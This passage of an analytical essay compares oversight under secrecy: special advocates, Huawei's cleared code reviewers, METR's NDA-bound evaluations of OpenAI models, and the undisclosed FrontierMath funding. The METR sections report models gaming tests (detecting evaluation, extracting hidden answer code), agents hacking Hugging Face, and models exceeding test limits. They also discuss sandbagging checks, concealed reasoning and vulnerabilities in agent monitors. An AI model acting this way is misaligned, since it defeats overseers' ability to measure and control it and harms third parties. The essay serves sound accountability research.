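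He therefore recommended that advocates should be able to attend mediation and tell the government privately if it was overstating its case. But he opposed publishing closed judgments even after the danger had passed, partly because losing parties might try to reopen their cases. This seems a mistake. We know how weak the judge's finding in the *Progressive* case was because the government eventually declassified his reasons.

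### The government's reply and later disputes

The government took 18 months to respond to Ouseley's 20 recommendations. Six weeks before the response, 25 special advocates, a majority of those practising, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. McCullough explains in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) that they objected to the lack of support, which added avoidable unfairness to the unfairness that secret evidence always brings. Their pay rates had also not changed since 2001.

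The government replied in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024). It promised two databases, more training and an office in Belfast, and it backed several changes to court rules. It refused to let advocates into mediation, saying that the talks dealt with open matters, usually in places unsuitable for secrets, and that advocates were "not best placed to decide what is open or closed material". The last point is fair, but Ouseley had proposed that advocates speak only to the government's side, which already knew the secrets. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, found the response underwhelming.

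A dispute in 2026 raised a more basic doubt about the advocates' independence. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government over its alleged part in his torture. His advocate, Rachel Toney, had earlier represented another prisoner with a similar claim. She still had the closed files from that case and used them to argue for wider disclosure in al-Libi's. In December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour. In January 2026, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from Special Advocate*, staff of the Government Legal Department removed papers from her safe, including legally privileged ones. The department also represents the government in court. The judge later held that advocates may generally use closed documents only in the case for which they received them. So the government had a point about the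 files, but that hardly justifies taking papers from an opposing lawyer's safe.

The advocates depend on a support office staffed by that same department. Tariq's lawyers objected to this in 2011. According to Chamberlain, the Supreme Court answered that there was no reason to doubt the separation between the office and the government's legal teams.

Some excluded people get no advocate. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *The Ruling on the Participation of a Special Advocate in Statutory Inquiries* (2025) records that most of the participating survivors and families asked for special advocates at the closed hearings on the 1998 attack, but the inquiry's chair refused. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* reports that one of the relatives challenged the refusal in the High Court in Belfast, which left it in place.

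### Cleared lawyers in American courts

American courts also let lawyers see secrets that their clients may not, but a cleared defence lawyer usually remains the client's own lawyer and can keep discussing the rest of the case with them. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the main statute on classified information in criminal trials, a judge can let the government replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts if this leaves the defence about as well off (Reagan 2013, *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for federal judges).

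There is a limit that British civil courts don't observe. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered the trial of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, whose cleared lawyer had read certain documents in full while he saw only redacted copies. The court accepted this, but held that the trial judge should not then have shown the jury the full versions. Prosecutors may keep a secret from the defendant or use it to convict him, but not both. (The court upheld his conviction anyway, because the other evidence was strong.)

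Sometimes the lawyer is the one who may not hear the secret. Anthony Shaffer, a former military intelligence officer, wanted to tell his lawyer classified facts. His old agency forbade it, although the lawyer had a clearance. Aftergood (2009), in *Court Favors Attorney’s Right to Classified Info*, reports that a judge found a constitutional right to share such facts when a lawyer needs them to advise the client.

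In civil cases the government can also claim a state-secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case and has led courts to dismiss some claims. A security clearance doesn't guarantee access. *Classified Information in Federal Court* (Reagan, 2008) describes lawsuits by Americans over warrantless surveillance in which the government gave judges some papers so secret that even the plaintiffs' cleared lawyers could not read them. The judges had to assess those papers without hearing an informed argument from the plaintiffs.

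## Huawei's source code: cleared reviewers who published bad news

Security-cleared reviewers in Britain read the confidential source code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, so that the government, and through it the public, could judge how far to trust the company's products. Like a special advocate, who argues over secret evidence so that a judge can decide a case, they worked with secrets to inform other people's decisions. Huawei paid their salaries, which could have encouraged them to go easy on the company. Yet the law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called one of the resulting reports the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then.

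### Who employed, paid and supervised the reviewers

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's telephone network. In 2010 it agreed on safeguards with the government, and that November it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level required for members of the intelligence services. GCHQ and Huawei chose the centre's head together, and either could refuse a candidate.

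In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ. The government's National Security Adviser did the review and concluded that a centre inside Huawei was the best way to keep "complete access" to the company's products, code and engineers. The adviser also recommended an oversight board, which began work in early 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and two telephone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

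The public got the board's annual report, but the detailed findings went to a small audience. The board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that since 2012 the centre had sent them to the government's technical experts, the affected network operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

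Board members also had a non-disclosure duty. They could not pass on information without the owner's written consent, but this duty was "without prejudice" to the board's duty to report each year. The board's first report left out two annexes, an agreement on how Huawei would deliver information and a letter guaranteeing the centre's independence. The report noted both omissions, gave commercial sensitivity as the reason, and said the board considered the delivery agreement appropriate. This was a simple redaction statement, in which an auditor publicly states what kind of material was removed, why, and whether it matters to the conclusions. The letter would still have been worth publishing, because readers had to take the independence it promised on trust.

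### Three favourable reports, then "limited assurance"

The 2015 report concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The centre had tested five products on their own and four in the context of a real network. The board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) reached the same conclusion, although three of the flaws found that year had required intervention in working networks. The 2017 report also reached that conclusion, according to the board's summary page, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

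In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, for two main reasons. The centre could not show that the code it inspected was the code running in British equipment. Also, some security-critical software that Huawei had bought from another company would lose its existing long-term support in 2020, often well before the products containing it reached the end of their lives.

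"Limited assurance" is a useful public finding because it lowers readers' confidence without revealing anything to an attacker, but it is easy to misread. The board later explained that the phrase meant Huawei's way of developing software made the risks hard to manage in the long run, and was not a comment on how secure British networks were at the time. The reports don't define a scale, so readers could see that the level of assurance had fallen but not how close it was to the lowest level.

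### Was this the code in the equipment?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Software then builds it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads the source code learns about the equipment only if the binary was built from that code.

Suppose an inspector reads and approves a router's source code, which lets a user in if the password is correct. But the router in the telephone exchange runs a binary built from a slightly different file that also lets in anyone who types *tulip*. The inspector's report is accurate, but it describes a file that wasn't used to build the router's software.

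To catch this, she can build her own binary from the approved source and compare it with the one in the router. This works only if building the same source twice gives the same binary. If the build software inserts the time of day or picks up stray files from an earlier job, the binaries will differ even though nobody has touched the password line, so she can't tell from a mismatch whether someone has added a secret entrance.

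Huawei's build process had faults of this kind. It used outdated tools, some of which could produce different output from the same source code, on computers that held many leftovers from previous builds. The centre could not recreate many of these set-ups.

The centre's first attempt at the comparison, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The 2013 review had therefore praised the centre for preserving complete access that it did not have, a mistake that could have happened without anyone lying.

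The public learned of the problem slowly. The 2015 report mentions tools for comparing binaries but not the failed attempt. The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary on the 2018 report, notes that three reports in a row had said the centre couldn't confirm the match, and that much of its testing might therefore be irrelevant to the equipment in use. The first two of those reports still reached a favourable overall conclusion, so anyone who read only the conclusions would have missed the most important caveat for two years.

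By the 2018 report, one of four trial products could be rebuilt reliably, but no operator could install that version. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight builds. The board still doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating the work as a special project for Britain rather than changing how it built software everywhere.

An AI auditor can face the same problem. If she tests a model in March, and the company trains it for another week and releases it in April under the same name, her results may be accurate only for a model that nobody uses. Checking that the two versions match is easier in one respect, because a model's weights are already part of what runs, so two people can compare a short digital fingerprint of the file without building software from source code. But customers use the weights together with filters and standing instructions that the company can change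 at any time. An auditor who works only through the company's interface never sees the file, so she needs the company's word or some technical proof of which model is answering.

### What the inspectors found

The board's *Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The centre evaluated 39 products in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that had taken over the government's side of the work, blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

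The report illustrated this with two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The newer one was an improvement, with only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The centre also counted how often the software used unsafe commands for copying data. Huawei's own rules discouraged these commands because they can write past the end of the memory set aside for the data. In one family of commands, more than 5,000 uses were safe and more than 600, or about 11 per cent, were unsafe. In another family, 22 per cent were unsafe. Some code gave an unsafe command a safe-sounding name. The board wrote that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

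One of these checks is worth copying because it revealed problems that Huawei's own presentation would not have. At a meeting in Shanghai, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC then picked a component itself, OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known vulnerabilities.

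Huawei did not dispute the main criticisms. After the 2018 report, a spokesman told Computer Weekly that the company was grateful for the feedback and was committed to addressing the issues. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but said it had seen no detailed plan for it, and that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

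The 2020 report kept the assurance at "limited". The number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly, which the NCSC attributed to better detection and some very badly written components rather than to a further decline in quality. The centre had also found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei introduced another major problem when it fixed them.

### Who checked the centre

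Each year the board commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to check that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors held security clearances, but Huawei's deputy chair had a say in choosing them. They examined budgets, staffing, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the release of findings. In the board's accounts of these audits, the auditors never reported a serious problem.

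The first audit found that Huawei's British management had calculated the staff's bonuses and that the centre's own managers learned the amounts only afterwards. The remedy was to let those managers review the final figures. The board rated the risk as low, which seems too lenient, since a reviewer has a reason to please whoever sets her bonus. A later audit found that three reports had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators formally received them. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat.

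The audits did not cover the staff's technical skill, who could get into the building or its computers, or whether a company-owned centre was a good idea. The NCSC judged the staff's technical skill and regularly called it world-class. The audits are decent evidence that Huawei wasn't steering the centre through its budget or staffing, but they are little help in estimating how many flaws the centre missed.

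### Complaints about detail and delay

*The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, dismissed that year's public report as "a meandering management report" and mocked its claim to have world-class researchers. This is unfair to the pages on OpenSSL and unsafe commands, but outsiders could not repeat the counts in them without the code. The board had said in 2018 that it meant to publish technical detail only periodically, when particular problems warranted it.

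A stronger complaint is that the repairs were slow. In 2010 the government first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and the tools used to build it. In 2016 the centre reported that many of the problems remained. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work showed that the centre was right. Huawei also took 18 months to start dealing with the ageing software in British networks, which had helped to lower the assurance in 2018. By December 2019, operators and Huawei had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards.

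The delay had some good reasons. The boards were spread across the country, and engineers often had to visit them. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Oversight Board said that Huawei and the operators had dealt with another 35 per cent during 2020 and that 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported lives, which left a quarter. The Strategist thought the centre's work had made Huawei's products more secure. But the Oversight Board had no power over what operators bought, so publishing a bad finding could not by itself get the equipment replaced.

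### The last change of wording

Because Huawei owned the centre, American trade sanctions on the company also covered it and made testing equipment harder to obtain. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still indirectly owned. By then the British government had decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The 2021 report forecast that operators would submit far fewer new products for testing, but described the centre as essential for managing the equipment already in place.

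In that report the board dropped the words "limited assurance". It found "no overall improvement" during 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected, but good progress on particular faults. It did not explain the change in wording or publish another table of technical defects. Perhaps a proposed telecommunications security law had made the old grade less relevant, since the board expected the law to address the long-term problems differently. But readers could not tell whether the board had raised the grade or stopped giving one.

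The same report disclosed that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. The board insisted that the NCSC must remain free to choose.

### Why Huawei could not stop the bad news

Huawei could dispute a report but not veto it. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, and the board promised in 2019 to consider Huawei's requests for commercial secrecy only as far as its duty to report allowed. Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to every report for which it recorded a unanimous vote, including the one on "serious and systematic defects". Their agreement makes the criticism more credible, but readers can't know whether they got milder wording in return.

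Huawei also had a strong reason to keep cooperating. The government treated the centre as a condition of having Huawei equipment in British networks, so closing it would have put sales at risk. An AI company that submits to a voluntary review has much less to lose by refusing the next one.

A yearly deadline also helped, because Parliament and the press would have noticed if the board had failed to report. The 2020 report came out in September rather than March, and its foreword attributed the delay to the pandemic and the work on American sanctions.

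The board also chose evidence that would persuade readers without helping attackers much. It published totals, percentages and the name of a free software library, but not the location of each flaw or the name of the ageing operating system. It printed the form of two lines of code to show how programmers had disguised unsafe commands. The board repeatedly decided against a confidential annex, so the public report contained its full analysis. The operators received the details they needed for repairs.

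Those operators and the NCSC could have noticed if the public report misdescribed the detailed findings. But the government was not a neutral judge of the scheme, because it had relied on these safeguards when it let Huawei into the networks. The board's praise of its own arrangements therefore deserves less trust than its criticism of Huawei. The 2019 report called the discovery of so many defects a sign of "the model working properly" and described the oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world".

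## Evaluations of OpenAI's models under non-disclosure agreements

Unlike Huawei's overseers, who had to report to the public every year, METR had neither a duty nor a right to report its findings when it first tested OpenAI's models. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of another nonprofit, examined GPT-4 and Claude under NDAs. It published an account of the work in March 2023, evidently with the companies' permission.

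METR said in 2024 that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, although some people had come to think of it as an auditor. It had run informal pilots of what an audit might involve, without the access that a proper evaluation needs. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. METR's testing of GPT-4 therefore did not mean that outsiders had approved the model.

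METR kept testing OpenAI's models in partnership with the company. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the models. It has also tested some models without the developer's involvement, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but then it has only the access that the public has.

### GPT-5 and the answers METR relied on

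OpenAI gave METR much more access to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, METR had three weeks, could read the model's reasoning in some tests, and received the key background information it asked for. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive outside human control.

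METR's main measurement was a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which a model's estimated success rate is 50 per cent. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a range of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

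A low figure could also mean that the model had held back. METR had another AI model search the reasoning from 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But that search would prove little if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, and only OpenAI knew whether it had. So METR sent the company a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist. In summary, OpenAI answered that:

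- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the computing power used in training;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results;
- it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

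METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation as a whole a big step forward and says that these answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. That's fair, since METR's earlier evaluations had left more of these questions open. But the conclusion now depended partly on whether OpenAI's answers were true.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later wrote that the redactions removed further details and "specific language" about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

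The redaction to the checklist matters most to a reader. "No known evidence that would directly contradict" METR's results is a careful phrase, and its value depends on who at OpenAI was asked and what counts as direct. METR could weigh the full answers, but the public has only a summary. Sato may be right that the redactions did not change METR's conclusions, but they could still be material, because the exact wording might change how confident a reader should be.

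Some of the published findings were uncomfortable for OpenAI. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the test, and in one run it identified the exact METR task. METR also pointed out that the evaluation had come too late. If the evaluation had found serious dangers, the best time to act would already have passed, because a company's staff can use a model, and thieves can steal it, before its release. To its credit, OpenAI published all this in its system card.

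### A two-week test and a forecast with a secret step

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI, of the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a tight schedule. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the 10th. On the 11th it told METR that the second version was final. On the 12th it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and published the final report on the 19th.

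The approval terms were the same as for GPT-5. METR again published a summary of OpenAI's answers, this time warning explicitly that it had not verified them and was assuming they were true. The summary included a new assurance that OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work in-house. Another entry gives only the statement that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions.

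That entry concerned a forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, which METR made by extending the past trend. To be cautious, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days before the release. The calculation gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR settled on an upper limit of 20 hours. METR wrote that the confidential information OpenAI then supplied let it judge the matter more confidently, and that it considered the 20-hour limit justified. Readers can follow the published calculation but can't check why the confidential information supported the limit.

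People can check forecasts against what happens next. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first got a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for a later model, GPT-5.4, and about 6 hours after disqualifying the runs in which the model had cheated. Both figures are below the limit. This comparison requires no secret information, but it is only a rough check, because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime and OpenAI may have had stronger unreleased models.

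### A report that OpenAI could not block

In early 2026 METR tried different terms in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which secrets could be made public.

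The companies had no right to approve the resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for permission, and made minor edits in response.

METR disclosed several limits on its reporting. Any company could leave the pilot silently at any time before approving the use of its information. A company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

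The option to leave silently partly weakened the companies' concessions. A company that expected bad news could not stop the report, but it could withdraw without readers knowing it had ever taken part. The pilot still improved on the earlier terms, because METR alone decided what to conclude from the facts the companies had approved for publication.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: an inconclusive result

The old terms returned in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its programming tool, and updated its answers to key questions from the pilot.

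METR did not consider any of its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon robust. It detected more frequent cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

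METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR's own measurement was not enough to support these conclusions, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI also had some power over that conclusion. In a footnote, METR wrote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidentiality, not to approve its conclusions, and said it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But OpenAI says its reviews also check factual accuracy, and it lists METR's GPT-5 report among the texts it has reviewed this way. Because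 the two sides describe the review differently, their informal understanding is a weak protection. METR did not list what, if anything, OpenAI had removed, and it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

OpenAI approved a text stating that its model cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that the company doesn't limit its approval to favourable findings. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, because METR has not reported one.

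METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported internal incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. The argument has some force, but it is strongest for models that are bad at hiding. METR acknowledged this, writing that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary pre-release test could not settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

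### Inside OpenAI after an incident

Some of that access came a few weeks later, because agents in an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-5.6 Sol and other models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days in July 2026. The attack is in some tension with METR's reassurance in June, though METR had been writing about whether OpenAI would notice a dangerous tendency, not how fast it could stop an attack.

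OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and shared more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. This was a concession, because OpenAI's usual contract makes its own terms confidential.

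OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the models' raw reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from a model. In a published redaction statement, METR also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

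The statement doesn't cover everything that OpenAI influenced. After OpenAI's feedback, METR made corrections and also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, so in August it could not say, as it could in June, that the review had left its tone unchanged. Some of these edits were probably improvements, and METR stands by its substantive claims. But it also wrote that its judgement calls were influenced by its awareness that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The report's facts are therefore more trustworthy than its wording.

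In October METR published the results of another project, in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR reported in its summary that they found several new vulnerabilities, so it was still publishing unfavorable findings.

### What OpenAI changed for outside testers in 2026

OpenAI described its changes in two documents. In one, the playbook of May 2026, it said it now gives testers specific advice on how to get the strongest performance from a model. It also asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, because a bare set-up can make a model look less capable than it is. It continues to give testers the model's reasoning where they need it, as it has for METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5.

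The playbook also recommends that a tester's report describe the exact system, the tools, the number of attempts, and how the testers looked for cheating, as far as security and confidentiality allow. Readers can judge the quality of a test much better with these details. But the playbook covers how to test and what to disclose, and does not change OpenAI's right to approve reports.

The second document followed two accidents. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute and by the testing company Irregular. It announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies risky tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, when to stop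 a test, and how to report an incident.

These are sensible things to tighten, and the accidents did happen. But testers also ask for weaker safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a stricter procedure could leave them with a less complete picture. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent testing, but its list did not include publication rights.

### METR's own rules on what its staff may say

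METR's staff say little partly because of contracts and partly because of METR's own confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026. Besides using the six levels and the animal codenames, METR keeps sensitive projects in silos. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, it makes a secret copy of its software that only the people on that evaluation can open. Staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name, even when both people in the conversation know which company it is.

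New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also lists easy mistakes, such as putting a secret in the title of a calendar event that appears on a screen outside a meeting room, or betting on a public prediction market when they may have inside knowledge.

The same list includes denying that METR has access to a model. If a METR employee truthfully answers "no" when a reporter asks about two companies' new models, but "no comment" about a third's, this reveals that METR is testing the third. The employee can keep that confidential only by refusing to answer about all three.

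Another rule forbids METR staff to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but except in official communications, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to doing some task. Such a remark from someone who has tested unreleased models would reveal something about those models.

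The rule is reasonable, and probably necessary if companies are to keep sharing secrets, but it can stop auditors from correcting false claims. Suppose a company's chief executive says in an interview that none of its models can do some dangerous thing, and an employee of METR has watched an unreleased one do it. She is not allowed to contradict him unless public evidence shows that he is wrong, so nobody should treat her silence as agreement.

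### Other companies' terms

METR's arrangements with OpenAI are unusually well documented. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, compared eight companies in a 2025 survey. The survey drew on the companies' publications and questionnaire answers, so much of what follows is their own description. A "helpful-only" model is a version that will answer any request, even a harmful one.

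| Company | Deepest access for outsiders | Longest access before release | May outsiders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early versions of the model | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only version, without filters | Two to three weeks | Freely, if they test the released model independently; otherwise after review and approval |
| Google DeepMind | Black-box access with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Not stated; company staff wrote the reports |
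| xAI | Helpful-only version | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only version | Not stated | Without approval, once the model is out |

The institute found nothing to record for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Google DeepMind's arrangement gives the public the least information. The company did not name its testers, who chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. OpenAI also writes its own summaries of outside testers' findings and has the final say on what goes into its system cards, but it shows the testers the summaries first so that they can correct factual errors.

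Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most generous publication terms, but the tester it named is an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A right to publish is valuable only if the tester is willing to embarrass the company, and a government body may have its own reasons to keep quiet.

OpenAI's outside tests finished after the model was in broad use inside the company, while xAI and Z.ai said theirs had finished before broad internal use. One entry in the survey is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. It records that METR had published "the full report" on GPT-5, but according to Sato, the published version lacked three kinds of material.

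The survey measured the companies against the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to the institute's summary, the code requires companies to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, and requires the evaluators to maintain strict confidentiality. The summary includes no right to publish.

### FrontierMath: a contract that hid the funder

METR's readers at least knew that OpenAI was involved, but in another case an NDA concealed the company's involvement. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Professional mathematicians had written the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished. The best models of the time solved less than 2 per cent of them.

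On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a little over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch issued a new version of its paper on the benchmark, adding a sentence that thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Few people seem to have noticed. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor published a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which pointed out the sentence and complained that the mathematicians had not known about the funding. The post quoted a November article in Ars Technica, which had reported that the problems were kept secret so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

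Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the FrontierMath problems and their solutions, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 came out, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and admitted that its December announcement had left out who owned the problems and who could see them. The public learned about OpenAI's funding on 20 December and about its access a month later.

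The mathematicians had signed NDAs too. According to The Decoder, these only required them to keep the problems secret, and most of the mathematicians believed that Epoch alone would use their work. Some might have refused to contribute if they had known otherwise. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Critics wanted the limits in writing and pointed out that a company can learn a lot from a test without training on it, for example by checking which of several versions of a model does best.

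As a safeguard, Epoch planned to withhold 50 problems from OpenAI. If o3 could really solve a quarter of such problems, it should solve about 12 or 13 of the 50, though chance variation would usually put the result anywhere between 7 and 19. A score of 3 would suggest that access to the other problems had helped a great deal. A score of 10 would be hard to interpret, so the check could reveal a large advantage but miss a small one. It also depends on the 50 problems being about as hard as the rest.

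In January 2025, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems it was still preparing, The Decoder reported. He may well have been right about the score, but for a month people had been citing it as a result on an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and had many of the answers.

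This NDA allowed Epoch to publish its results but hid a fact that readers needed to interpret them, so the omission was material even if every number was correct. A few words would have been enough to warn readers without revealing any mathematics or trade secrets.

One critic suggested asking Epoch directly whether it had any other undisclosed funder. This is a good use of the reporter's trick from METR's policy. If a group routinely answers "no", people will notice when it declines to answer.

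The scores are now much less interesting, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned even harder problems, but it promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they took part. It now publishes a list of its funders with dates and amounts, including a $70,000 grant in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. The list will prevent another case of undisclosed funding only if Epoch also turns down contracts that forbid it to name a funder.

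## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its work with OpenAI, METR mainly tested models, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. With Anthropic, METR has also reviewed the company's own case that its models pose little risk, including parts the public can't see, and said publicly whether it agrees. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In each one it disclosed what rights Anthropic had over the text, so readers can see how the terms changed.

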